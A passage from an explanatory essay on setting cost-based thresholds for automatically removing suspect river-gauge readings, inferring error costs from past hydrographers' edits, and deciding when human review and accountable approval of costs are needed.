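Under the fifth premise, the readings contain no information about costs, but people can still give that information to a program. Charles Elkan derived a general form of the threshold rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and engineers can add the version above to a screening program in one line of code. The program can then apply a threshold of 0.95 to the live feed and 0.20 to the trend dataset without a person looking at the readings.

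Regulators already make some of these value judgements in advance. EPA did so in its rules on missing power-plant data and wildfire smoke, though people still have to judge the evidence in each smoke case.

A more advanced program might estimate the costs from past decisions. Suppose staff usually removed readings with a fault probability above 0.2 and kept the rest. Under the threshold rule, they were acting as if a false reading cost four times as much as a lost true one. That would be sensible if they had been preparing data for trend studies. But if the agency then used the program on its live feed, it would remove the possible flood reading at p = 0.3, with an expected cost of 70 instead of the 1.5 expected from keeping it.

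Past edits also combine what hydrographers knew with how harmful they thought false readings were. Suppose a hydrographer removed a reading to which the model gave a fault probability of only 0.1. The hydrographer may have thought false readings were very harmful, or may have visited the site and seen a frozen sensor. The edit looks the same in both cases. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) described a general form of this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is about inferring goals from behaviour. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, so the program needs further assumptions to choose among them.

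A provenance record that gave the reason and the intended use for each edit would make the inference much safer. Even then, the program would learn what staff had done, which may not be what the public would want. If an office had always deleted doubtful flood peaks because they made its annual statistics untidy, the program could learn to do the same.

### What people have to decide

The argument is sound, and it shows that the costs of mistakes must come from a source other than the pattern of readings. Someone accountable must therefore state the intended uses and the costs, or at least approve the ones a program proposes. However, the argument does not show that a person must review every reading.

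The same costs determine when a review is worthwhile. Suppose a review always finds the right answer and costs 1, in the same units as the table. It is worthwhile only if the better of the two automatic choices has a higher expected cost. For the flood reading at p = 0.3, the better choice is to keep the reading, at an expected cost of 1.5, so the forecaster should review it. For the trend study, the better choice has an expected cost of 0.7, so a review would waste effort.

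With these numbers, checking a flood reading is worthwhile when its fault probability is between 0.20 and 0.99, but checking is never worthwhile for the trend study. An agency could use this calculation to set the boundaries of HydroGEM's "uncertain" tier. Real checks are slower and less reliable than the calculation assumes, which would narrow the range. A forecaster with ten minutes to issue a warning may have to keep the reading and check it afterwards.

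For the invented gauge, a written statement of use could fit on one page. It might specify that live warnings use stage, that software must not remove a high stage reading unless its fault probability exceeds 0.95, and that the website withholds discharge while ice affects the rating curve. The trend dataset would have its own threshold. The statement would name the manager who approved these choices and require a review by a set date, or sooner if a new user, such as a waterworks, began to rely on the gauge.

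When users' interests conflict, a manager's approval is not enough. A town downstream may want every doubtful high reading to trigger an alert, while a dam operator who has to release water after each alert wants fewer of them. No calculation can determine how much weight each interest deserves, so a public agency should publish the weights it uses and let both sides challenge them.

People are still needed at individual gauges, mostly because a hydrographer who drills through the ice supplies information that neither the model nor the stage record contains. A person should also review events unlike anything in the training data, because the model's probability may be badly wrong. The threshold rule would then use the wrong probability, although its costs are right.

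No statement of use can anticipate every later purpose. For much of the twentieth century, Canada's gauging programme published discharge but not the water levels used to calculate it. Researchers who study ice-jam floods need those levels, and can recover them only where the agency kept the original records.
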